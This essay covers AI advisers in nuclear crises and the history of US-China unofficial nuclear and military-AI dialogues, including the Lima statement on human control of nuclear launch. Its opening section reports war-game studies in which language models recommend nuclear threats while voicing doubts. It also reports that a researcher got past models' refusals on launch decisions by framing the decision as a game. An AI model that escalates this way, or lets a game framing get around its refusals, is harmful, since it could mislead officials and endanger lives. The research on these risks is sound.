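Sensitivity to prompts is a more serious problem. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports a test with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation. Changing the format of the players' character descriptions, but not their meaning, cut cooperation by 76 percentage points. Nuclear war games may be just as sensitive to prompts.

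These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. They are more useful for identifying what can change its advice, such as a deadline, the country it advises or the language it reasons in. All of these factors would be present in a real crisis; a missile warning, for example, leaves very little time to decide.

The same tendencies could affect a model that only writes summaries or lists options. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model that often suggests nuclear threats could make them seem normal. Rivera and colleagues worried that officials could rely too heavily on a model's advice, a form of automation bias, and effectively leave the model in charge.

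There is less evidence on how models summarise crises than on how they make decisions in them. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes how models assessed a real conflict involving Iran, after damage to the Natanz nuclear facility. They mostly judged nuclear use highly unlikely and nuclear threats plausible, which seems sensible. But some models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash, put too much weight on the fighting and overestimated the chance that Iran would formally leave its non-proliferation commitments. A busy leader could easily miss an error like this in an intelligence summary.

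### What a norm could ask of an AI adviser

None of these researchers proposes rules for states to agree on. Elbaum and Panter offer instructions that a staff officer could add to a prompt, and Jensen and colleagues recommend practices for people who test models. The suggestion that governments could adopt either as a norm is an inference from the results, as are the other suggestions here.

A norm could require an AI adviser to state its uncertainty. Jensen and colleagues want testers to repeat each question and report how often the answers agree, and a leader's staff could do the same with a system in use. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, the leader should also know what it recommended in the other three. A model's own statements of doubt are not enough. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation"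 and made a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

Showing the evidence against an attack could mean that the adviser lists the reasons to think a report of incoming missiles is false. None of these experiments tested that, but Gemini's "crying wolf" forecast shows why the contrary evidence should appear separately from the conclusion. If the adviser suggests a strike, it would also set out the case against striking, including the harm to people. In Touchent's English runs with Claude Sonnet, when the state was already winning, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning mentioned moral or human harm and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent cautions that this does not prove that the moral language caused the restraint. Asking a model to stage a debate might not produce a real counter-argument, because Lamparth's simulated teams agreed so readily.

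The option to wait has the most direct support, because Elbaum and Panter showed that a prompt about de-escalation can change what a model does. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of answers left out requesting more information and consulting allies. A norm could require an adviser to include such options every time. It should probably also require the adviser to explain the possible gains and risks of waiting, since Payne's models had eight ways to make a concession and never chose any of them.

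Finally, an adviser could refuse to issue orders. Some models already refuse direct questions about launching nuclear weapons, but Touchent got past these refusals by calling the decision a game. A norm that relied only on refusals would be easy to defeat, so the norm should also bar connecting the adviser to any system that can transmit a launch order.

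## What did the US-China nuclear talks of 2004 to 2019 achieve?

Before the United States and China could agree on rules for an AI adviser, their experts would need to be able to discuss nuclear command. They have some practice from the Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons, for which American and Chinese officials, military officers and scholars met 22 times between 2004 and 2019. Participants say the two sides came to understand each other much better. But the meetings never led to regular official talks, and evidence of a large Chinese nuclear build-up emerged soon after they ended.

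Most of the public information about the talks comes from participants. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) collects essays by two Americans and two Chinese who attended. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll 2020) reviews the meeting reports, and *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro 2022) draws lessons for future talks. Roberts and Santoro both helped organise the meetings, and the US agency that funded the meetings also funded Santoro and Gromoll's review. The participants know the talks well, but they have an interest in finding them worthwhile.

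### Who met and who paid

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, spent about $5 million on the talks over 15 years. The two militaries had almost no official nuclear contact, and Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, wanted them to "demystify" themselves to each other. American organisers also hoped the meetings would prepare the way for official talks.

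The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran the American side at first. Pacific Forum then took over, working with the Naval Postgraduate School. Their main Chinese partner was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Meetings usually alternated between Beijing, where they were larger and more formal, and Hawaii, where more of the participants were scholars.

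The first Beijing meeting had 29 participants. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes in Roberts's volume that the talks became a Track 1.5 dialogue only in 2009, and that attendance grew to more than 80. China sent officers, diplomats and weapons scientists. The United States sent officials from three departments and former commanders of its nuclear forces. Officers from China's nuclear missile force, now called the Rocket Force, stayed away at first, then sat against the back wall, and eventually presented papers. Nobody was supposed to quote participants by name.

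### From vocabulary to war games

Participants spent much of the first few years explaining official policies and working out what each side's words meant. Chinese participants disliked the word "deterrence", which suggested blackmail to them. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons or start an arms race. The Chinese thought the phrase covered the whole relationship, and wondered whether Washington was asking China to stop rising. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took four or five years to reach a common understanding of such basic terms.

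The talks became more useful when participants began to reveal debates within their own side. In 2008 the Americans learned that Chinese leaders had reviewed their pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, known as the no-first-use policy, and had kept it. The leaders chose to improve China's forces rather than greatly enlarge them, because a large increase would contradict the country's "peaceful rise".

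The organisers also ran tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. The Chinese had at first vetoed crisis management as an agenda item, but both sides thought they could speak more freely if the exercise was about fictional countries or India and Pakistan.

One discussion exposed a dangerous misunderstanding. Chinese participants argued that destroying US satellites early in a war would de-escalate it, because American forces rely on satellites and would have to back off. The Americans replied that such an attack would escalate the war sharply and might even warrant a nuclear response. The Chinese participants seemed incredulous. This exchange is probably the best single argument for the talks, because a misunderstanding like this could start a nuclear war and is hard to spot in official policy papers.

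Participants said little about AI. Yao lists it among the technologies they discussed after 2009, but Li Bin of Tsinghua University, who also contributed to Roberts's volume, recalls that technologies other than missile defence received "little or no attention". The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI began only around the time these talks ended.

### Why the talks stopped

China never agreed to the regular official talks the Americans wanted. Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed on an official nuclear dialogue in 2006, and the two defence ministries held a seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. A US arms sale to Taiwan then derailed the follow-up meeting. When Americans asked again, the Chinese said they would engage "when the conditions are ripe", but did not say what the conditions were. US officials began to warn that they would not support the unofficial talks for ever.

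In 2018 the Chinese side postponed the Beijing round, citing new US sanctions on the PLA's weapons-development department and its head. No Rocket Force officers came to Hawaii in 2019. DTRA gave the Chinese organisers until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting, and ended the talks when they did not.

The two sides explain this differently. Roberts says that the meetings were producing fewer new insights and that the US government felt it had to carry out its threats. Yao emphasizes the Trump administration's hostility to China more. Chinese participants had trouble getting visas, and several faced harassment at US airports.

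### What participants gained, and what they did not

Participants from both countries list similar gains. They built a shared vocabulary, learned what the other side feared, and met people they could contact later. According to Yao, the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use pledge was sincere, although they still doubted that it would hold in an extreme crisis. Most of the Chinese came to accept that refusing to make the same pledge did not mean the US planned to strike first. The meetings also helped train younger experts and newly appointed officials.

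Roberts lists several disappointments besides the lack of official talks. The two sides did not agree on what makes their relationship dangerous, or on what it should look like in future. Neither side got the restraint it wanted. The Americans had hoped China would declare a limit on its arsenal, and the Chinese wanted limits on US missile defence.

In 2021, analysts found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in China's western desert. Reuters' *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024) cites a 2023 Pentagon estimate that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030.

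This build-up also casts some doubt on how much the Americans had learned. Chinese participants had told them many times that China would not seek parity with the United States. They had also warned that US missile defences and precise conventional weapons could force China to build more nuclear weapons. The Americans therefore had reason to expect some growth, but perhaps not on this scale. Roberts acknowledged in 2020 that the talks had not settled the American debate about how China's nuclear forces would develop.

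Better understanding among a few dozen regular participants has also done little for the wider US-China relationship. Zhao argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape that relationship.

### Vulnerability, missile defence, first use and secrecy

The talks exposed four disputes that remain unresolved. The deepest is about mutual vulnerability, a condition in which neither country can protect itself from the other's nuclear retaliation. In almost every session, Chinese participants looked for a sign that Washington accepted this condition. Senior Americans conceded that it was already an "objective fact", but said that no president could announce it to Congress, the public and allies such as Japan. Some US policymakers also feared that Chinese leaders would take such a statement as appeasement and behave more aggressively in a crisis. Chinese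 participants suspected that Washington was refusing because it hoped to escape vulnerability.

Missile defence made this suspicion worse. US officials said that their homeland defences could stop only a small attack, such as one from North Korea, and were not meant to stop a large one from Russia or China. This did not reassure the Chinese, because China's strategy was to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever missiles survived. Those might be few enough for a defence designed for North Korea to stop.

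Later US decisions have given China more to worry about. Congress removed the word "limited" from the law stating the purpose of national missile defence. In January 2025 President Trump announced a much larger system, the "Golden Dome". Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) counts it among the signs that nuclear-armed states are choosing deterrence over cooperation.

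The Chinese also pressed the United States to pledge no first use of nuclear weapons. The Americans replied that nobody could verify such a pledge, and that it would alarm Japan and South Korea, which rely on US nuclear protection and might build their own weapons without it. Some Chinese participants thought China's own pledge could not hold if a conventional attack were destroying its nuclear forces. Some also asked whether the pledge applied to Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China.

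Santoro and Gromoll find China's position muddled, because a country that trusted a US pledge would not need forces for retaliation. This seems unfair, since a state can reasonably want a promise and still prepare in case the other side breaks it.

On transparency, the Chinese argued that the weaker side needs secrecy. An attacker who does not know how many missiles China has, or where they are, cannot be confident of destroying them all. The Americans answered that secrecy leads their planners to assume the worst. Both arguments make sense given the size of each country's arsenal, so more explanation is unlikely to settle the disagreement. In later years, however, some Chinese participants suggested that China might accept inspections under a specific, narrow agreement more easily than general openness. China would probably also resist a request to describe the AI in its command network,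 unless the request was similarly narrow.

### Were the talks worth having?

Critics of such dialogues complain that participants recite talking points. The organisers admit this happened in the early years, and Roberts notes the Americans did it too. The organisers reply that people who meet regularly become more candid, and that from the late 2000s Chinese participants sometimes contradicted each other in front of the Americans. But Lewis Dunn, a former US arms control official who also wrote for Roberts's volume, says the group kept returning to old complaints instead of building on earlier agreement. Santoro concedes that participants rarely tried to solve the problems they identified, except sometimes in tabletop exercises.

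A more serious objection is that the Chinese participants had little influence. According to Roberts, the Chinese experts seemed unanimous that Beijing should accept the US invitation to official talks, but the Communist Party rejected their advice. The organisers reply that these experts still helped Chinese leaders interpret US policy, and that Americans had few other chances to meet PLA officers. The American participants had a similar problem. They learned why US assurances on missile defence were failing, but Washington kept trying to reassure China in the same way.

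The talks may also have given China an excuse to avoid official ones. Chinese participants eventually argued that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 talks were working so well. At a workshop in 2020, they said that American insistence on official talks had hindered a useful unofficial channel. Santoro accepts that unofficial talks should not substitute for official talks, and wants future unofficial talks to make official dialogue their explicit goal.

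Events after 2019 give little support to the idea that Track 1.5 was an obstacle to official talks. China did not turn to official talks once the unofficial ones ended. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the two governments last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to follow up because of US arms transfers to Taiwan. Relations were also worsening for other reasons, so the effect of ending the Track 1.5 talks is hard to isolate.

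Some Americans thought China got more out of the meetings because the US side disclosed more. Santoro and Gromoll answer that most of the American information was already public, whereas the Chinese information was rare. This is plausible, but it is also the conclusion a sponsor of the talks would prefer.

### What would count as evidence

Santoro thinks it is impossible to know whether the talks brought official dialogue closer. Smaller effects should be easier to find. Researchers could look for an idea that appears in a dated meeting report and later in a government document, then ask the officials who wrote the document where they got it. Roberts says the talks informed US policy partly through "a few trial balloons", but does not identify them.

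The argument about satellites would be a good test of whether the talks had an effect. If Chinese military writing became more cautious about attacking satellites, and participants had briefed the people who wrote it, the talks would probably deserve some credit. The participants' accounts do not cover whether this happened.

Forecasts could test whether participants came to understand each other better. Before one government announced a new nuclear policy, researchers could ask both attendees and similar experts who had not attended to predict how the other government would react. If the two groups did equally well, the talks might have built friendships more than knowledge of the other side.

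Evidence from other unofficial talks is mixed. Li says contacts between American and Chinese experts helped to prepare the nuclear test-ban treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Santoro points out that long-standing ties between American and Russian experts did not prevent or limit the collapse of relations between their governments. Unofficial talks may help governments reach agreements only when the governments already want them, but three cases are too few to be sure.

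### Have they resumed?

American and Chinese experts are discussing nuclear weapons again, mostly in Track 2 talks. In March 2024, Pacific Forum took about half a dozen Americans to Shanghai to meet Chinese scholars and former PLA officers. Reuters called the meeting both "semi-official" and "Track Two", but the second label fits better because the State Department did not take part. The Chinese participants said that China could win a conventional war over Taiwan and would not make nuclear threats. They also said that China's nuclear policy had not changed, and gave no details of its nuclear build-up.

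The old disagreements have come back too. *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, describes a January discussion with Santoro about the Pacific Forum's Track 2 talks. The discussion focused on how differently the United States and China see arms control, risk reduction and transparency.

Other organisations run similar meetings. The Chinese foundation that hosted the earlier Beijing talks co-convened a Track II dialogue on Indo-Pacific security in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) describes five days of Track II talks on strategic stability in July 2025. NTI's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep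 Diplomacy Moving* (2026) describes a narrower dialogue, on protecting nuclear materials and facilities, that began in 2018 and last met in July 2026.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, also runs talks on preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. In November, NTI (2026) reported that former senior US officials had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing on that subject. After the previous round, in 2025, the American participants were invited to a Track 1.5 arms control forum in Changsha, China, according to a meeting summary by NTI (2026). Of these meetings, the Changsha forum is the closest to the old format.

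On 19 November 2026, Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though the Arms Control Association notes that their statement set out no steps for managing those risks. If the three governments do meet, experts in the unofficial talks will be able to send their ideas to an official dialogue, which participants in the 2004 to 2019 talks never had.

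## What have unofficial talks on AI and nuclear weapons produced?

American and Chinese experts began regular unofficial talks on military AI in October 2019, just as the older nuclear meetings were ending. Since then they have published two glossaries, simulated crises and agreed that humans should control the launch of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The organisers see a connection between the talks and this endorsement, but there is little public evidence for it. Other unofficial talks on military AI, including a series for experts from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5), have had even less visible effect on governments.

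Most of these organisers call their talks Track II, but the US-China series that met in Beijing in August 2026 is called Track 1.5. That series began in 2023, according to MLex.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented talks are between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In a Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), participants from both sides described how the talks work. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled that Tsinghua held a session on AI at a peace forum in July 2019. Brookings then asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two institutions could start a dialogue, and the first round took place that October.

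By January 2025 the teams had met 11 times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl, a former undersecretary of defence in the Biden administration, led the American team. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the businessman Andrew Forrest founded, paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, worried about an arms race in which each country rushed unreliable AI into its forces because it expected the other to do so. Meserole also believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between the two superpowers and then reached other countries, and hoped that norms for AI could spread the same way.

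The teams published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak freely. Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos on agreed topics. Meserole thought the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they will expect China to field AI carelessly, and may do the same to keep up. A Chinese memo that describes the same failures gives them less reason to expect this, although it doesn't show that the Chinese military will act on what Chinese scholars know.

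Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios. The first set included AI and nuclear use, and the participants were able to discuss it, though she had expected nuclear weapons to be a difficult subject. Other scenarios covered the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon and disinformation made with AI. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side.

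The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side feared most. The format makes agreement easier, because almost nobody wants an accidental war. She called her account "pretty optimistic" and said the games had also exposed disagreements, but gave no examples.

Lu Chuanying, who took part in the games, remembered that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. Kahl said the two teams had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, but he did not say when they found this. The date matters because US officials were publicly proposing the same thing by 2023.

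### Two glossaries

The teams also found that they were using the same words to mean different things. A working group on terminology first met by video on 10 August 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). A year later each team published its own glossary, so neither had to accept the other's definitions. The American glossary and its Chinese counterpart, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), both begin with weapons. Xiao said the teams had been encouraged to try by the P5's joint glossary of nuclear terms, which appeared in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Writing separate glossaries was probably a good way to avoid such long discussions.

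The American glossary, Brookings (2024), draws on Pentagon documents where it can, but none of its definitions is official. It sets three conditions for "meaningful human control" of a weapon:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using it.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and the operators have had proper training, so that the control is effective.

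This standard is demanding, and the Lima statement sets no such conditions. A president who orders a strike within minutes because of a false AI-generated warning has made the decision personally, but that decision would be hard to call informed.

Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the working group in 2023, said that the group discussed this term both to agree on a definition and to understand how each country's technological traditions and security culture shape its idea of control. That aim is modest, but the older nuclear talks spent years on the phrase "strategic stability" because they lacked a similar effort. The American glossary now defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. This is broader in one way than what Americans meant in the older talks, because it covers all military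 force and not only nuclear weapons, but it leaves out arms races.

Both sides have kept adding terms. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American additions include loss of control, unintentional escalation and an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". The American side still has no entry for nuclear command, control and communications, so officials negotiating about that system would first have to define it.

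### How the Lima statement came about

Governments had made promises about human control of nuclear weapons well before the glossaries appeared. The United States pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, the analyst Paul Scharre noted in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024). Britain and France made similar commitments. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said one way to manage nuclear risk would be to require a human in the loop for the "command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

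Just before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense was sceptical in *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), because neither country had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit. The two governments made no such pledge and instead announced a channel for official talks on AI.

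US officials kept asking China and Russia to match the American, British and French declarations that humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, did so publicly on 2 May 2024 (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*, Reuters). In March, China's ambassador to the United Nations had said that "relevant weapon systems" should stay under human control at all times. Analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group took this to mean that Beijing agreed with Washington on the norm. One of them thought China might still withhold an explicit statement because of other disputes, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

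The official AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly. The US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. They wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). China sent political and foreign-policy officials, led by the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, which translates the Chinese account, found very limited consensus and no agreement.

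Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and takes part in its Track II talks, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast. He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which let the two sides arrive with different expectations. In August, Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, held talks in Beijing. The Chinese account of those talks pointed to a second intergovernmental dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it did not take place under Biden.

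In addition to the official talks in Geneva, the two governments set up a working group on nuclear command and control issues in 2024, according to the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Kimmel does not say what the group discussed or whether it worked on the Lima statement.

China's position was still unclear in the autumn. At a press briefing after the Lima meeting, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a document in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak for Beijing, but that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*).

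### Did the experts lay the groundwork?

The people behind the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue differ in how much influence they claim for it. Kahl said only that the presidents had endorsed a principle the experts had already agreed on, and that the teams were proud of this. Forrest went further, telling the webinar that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". From the Chinese side, an early 2024 article in China-US Focus argued that Track II talks were laying an important foundation for direct government talks.

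Forrest's claim doesn't fit the dates. The glossaries came out less than three months before Lima, and Sullivan had publicly proposed the principle the year before. The work on terminology could have helped indirectly, for example by making Chinese advisers more comfortable with the subject, but it can't have been the source of the pledge.

What happened in Geneva also weakens the claim that unofficial dialogue helps prepare official talks. By then the expert teams had met nine times and should have known what the other side wanted to discuss. In January 2024 Hass and Graham Webster had also warned, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, that without common objectives the official talks could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances". Four months later, the governments failed to follow this good advice. Experts can't choose whom a government sends to a meeting, so Geneva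 is not proof that their dialogue was useless. It does suggest that official talks can suffer from a lack of preparation even when outside experts have done much of the work.

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, credits official diplomacy for the Lima statement, which he says took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would separate China from Moscow. He calls Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for official ones, and does not mention them as a source of the statement. He was one of the people responsible for the negotiation, so he has a reason to emphasise how hard it was. But his account includes a documented public proposal, a failed attempt at Woodside and a later success, which is more than anyone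 has published about how the experts' ideas might have reached the presidents.

The earlier American, British and French pledges must also have helped. Washington had already made the promise it was asking China to make, so it gave up nothing by repeating it. The pledges explain the timing less well, because they did not persuade China at Woodside or in Seoul.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the promise required little of either country, because each government already wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons for its own reasons and they only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. Others had expected this. Scharre called the pledge "a low bar to clear", and Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Axios in *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) that it would be no huge sacrifice but would have symbolic value. Sullivan said in Lima that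 he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

China took a year to make the promise, probably because it carried diplomatic risks, even though it required little military sacrifice. Besides the problem with Russia, China had for months resisted taking part in any nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and a joint statement could look like a first step into them. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* suggests that Russia's nuclear threats had alarmed Beijing and made it more willing to talk, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

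That leaves the experts a supporting role. They did have ways to reach their governments. Kahl had recently held one of the Pentagon's most senior posts, and CISS does research for China's Foreign Ministry, according to its 2026 summary of its talks with Europeans. But there is no public evidence that this idea reached either government through them. The organisers also don't seem to have expected it to succeed first. In the spring of 2024, Xiao and Zhu wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two countries might find it easier to agree on social governance than on military security.

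Two years later, the Tsinghua team's own account was cautious. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao presents Geneva and Lima as steps the governments took and describes Track II as a supplementary channel that can eventually support official talks. That seems about right for Lima, since the governments had the idea without the experts and would probably have reached the statement without them. Five years of discussion may have made the statement easier for Chinese advisers to recommend, but only someone who worked on it in Beijing could say whether it did.

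### After Lima

The Brookings-Tsinghua talks have since moved towards the risks of advanced AI in general. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). They discussed nuclear security but concentrated on what "loss of control" means, how to grade AI risks and how to keep AI away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

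Members of both teams also contributed to a joint publication in late 2025, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. It starts with a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system dangerously. A military platform then acts, the action does damage, and the harmed state responds, perhaps with AI systems of its own that could also fail. Because nobody has the data to estimate how likely such a crisis is, she suggests that governments could set priorities by counting the scenarios they can foresee, or by asking which systems are closest to being ready for use.

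The replies are more specific about nuclear weapons. Kahl proposes adding to the Lima statement a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command network. Sun argues that states should be able to demonstrate human control, not just assert it, because in many systems the person does little more than give formal approval. He would allow nuclear command systems to have a human either in the loop or "on the loop". On the loop usually means that the system can act by itself while a person supervises and can step in. For a launch decision, that would be much weaker than the American pledge of 2022. A one-sentence statement by two presidents can hide this sort of difference, and experts are well placed to find it.

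Each contributor to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* wrote a separate section under their own name, so the publication isn't a joint position. Xiao's section, which CISS also published as Xiao (2025), treats Lima as a precedent for agreements on other existential questions. Sun wrote in 2026 that China and the United States should encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. Experts from all five countries had already been discussing how to do this.

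### The Normandy P5 Initiative

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank based in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy have run the Normandy P5 Initiative since 2021. It takes its name from a 2019 manifesto by Nobel Peace laureates and other thinkers, who warned that nuclear war could start by intent, incident or accident. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, has helped fund it. A session on AI and nuclear command went well at a roundtable in December 2023, so the organisers made the subject their theme for 2024.

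These meetings could be Track 2 or Track 1.5. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) describes a dialogue with non-government experts, which would make it Track 2. But Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) lists political leaders and military officials among the participants in the December 2024 meeting. If any of them were still serving, Track 1.5 would be more accurate. The organisers also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors separately, so they had a direct way to pass on ideas.

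The experts met online on 24 June 2024. By then, the five governments had failed to agree even on a general declaration that humans would remain responsible for decisions on nuclear use. The organisers' summary gives several reasons for the governments' caution. Nuclear command is secret, and the five are competing with each other. Some governments thought the technology was not mature enough to need discussion, and some denied there was any risk. The summary doesn't attribute these reasons to particular countries.

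Other sources point to Russia as an obstacle. Sullivan says Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and an analyst quoted by GZERO Media thought Moscow might want to fold the issue into a much larger negotiation with Washington. The Lima statement needed only China's and America's consent, while a declaration by all five governments would also need Russia's. This probably explains, better than anything about AI, why China and the United States could agree in November when the five had not agreed by June.

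The experts nonetheless thought a joint declaration should be achievable because all five states had already said something similar, the three Western powers together and the other two separately. This was optimistic, since Dean had still been asking China and Russia for such a statement seven weeks earlier. China's remark about "relevant weapon systems" came close, but it did not specifically promise human control over nuclear use.

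They also disagreed about whether AI in nuclear command could be discussed separately from cyber attacks and threats to satellites. Many participants insisted that it could not, but the summary also suggests that a declaration would be possible if governments kept the issue separate from everything else. A wider agenda better reflects how a nuclear crisis might start, but it gives every government more reasons to say no.

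When the experts met again in Geneva in December 2024, they welcomed the Lima statement and discussed how to put it into practice. They agreed most clearly that a human should always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. On other points, the two organisers' accounts of the meeting differ noticeably.

| | Geneva Centre for Security Policy | Strategic Foresight Group |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and similar AI | Militaries should not use them, least of all in nuclear systems | If a state uses probabilistic AI to detect threats, it should have another source for comparison |
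| Transparency | Critical, though sensitive | Ideal but difficult, because it would need verification that seems impractical in the short term |

The two accounts differ greatly on neural networks. The Geneva account would rule out most of the AI that militaries are now interested in, while the other would allow it in early warning on one condition. Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) states that participants expressed conflicting views and that the summary is not a consensus document. Its proposals, such as a quick line for reporting AI malfunctions, therefore had the support of at least one participant, but not necessarily the joint endorsement of experts from five nuclear powers.

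The organisers wanted the official P5 Process, in which the five governments discuss nuclear issues, to take up the subject through its new experts' track. That would have clearly shown influence, but neither organiser reports that it happened.

### Thailand and Europe

While officials met in Geneva in May 2024, another group of Americans and Chinese held Track 2 talks on AI in Thailand. Before they left, retired general Shanahan and an unnamed former senior US official spoke to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Shanahan gave AI in nuclear command as one reason to hold such talks, but the group's work was about conventional weapons.

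The group had started with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. In one exercise, an AI-enabled weapon from "Green-Land" killed a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of a fault in the algorithm. The participants soon saw that Blue-Land would never believe the death was an accident unless Green-Land had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency. The former official thought the exercise convinced the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough.

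By 2024 the Americans wanted to finalise standards for testing military AI, including rules for investigating accidents. The rules were meant to let the other country trust that investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. The same problem of trust would arise, with far less time to investigate, if an AI fault disabled a satellite that carried nuclear orders.

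The talks were not always friendly. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, one Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four chance of an accident, he asked whether the toll would be "one dead American". The former official thought the participant might have been joking, and also called him a "Chinese official", although these were meant to be Track 2 talks.

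The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. This is a more definite link to government than most unofficial talks have, but DefenseScoop does not report that the Pentagon adopted the standards. Participants in this group also claim some credit for getting AI onto the agenda at Woodside, so participants in at least two sets of Track 2 talks now claim to have influenced what Biden and Xi agreed on AI.

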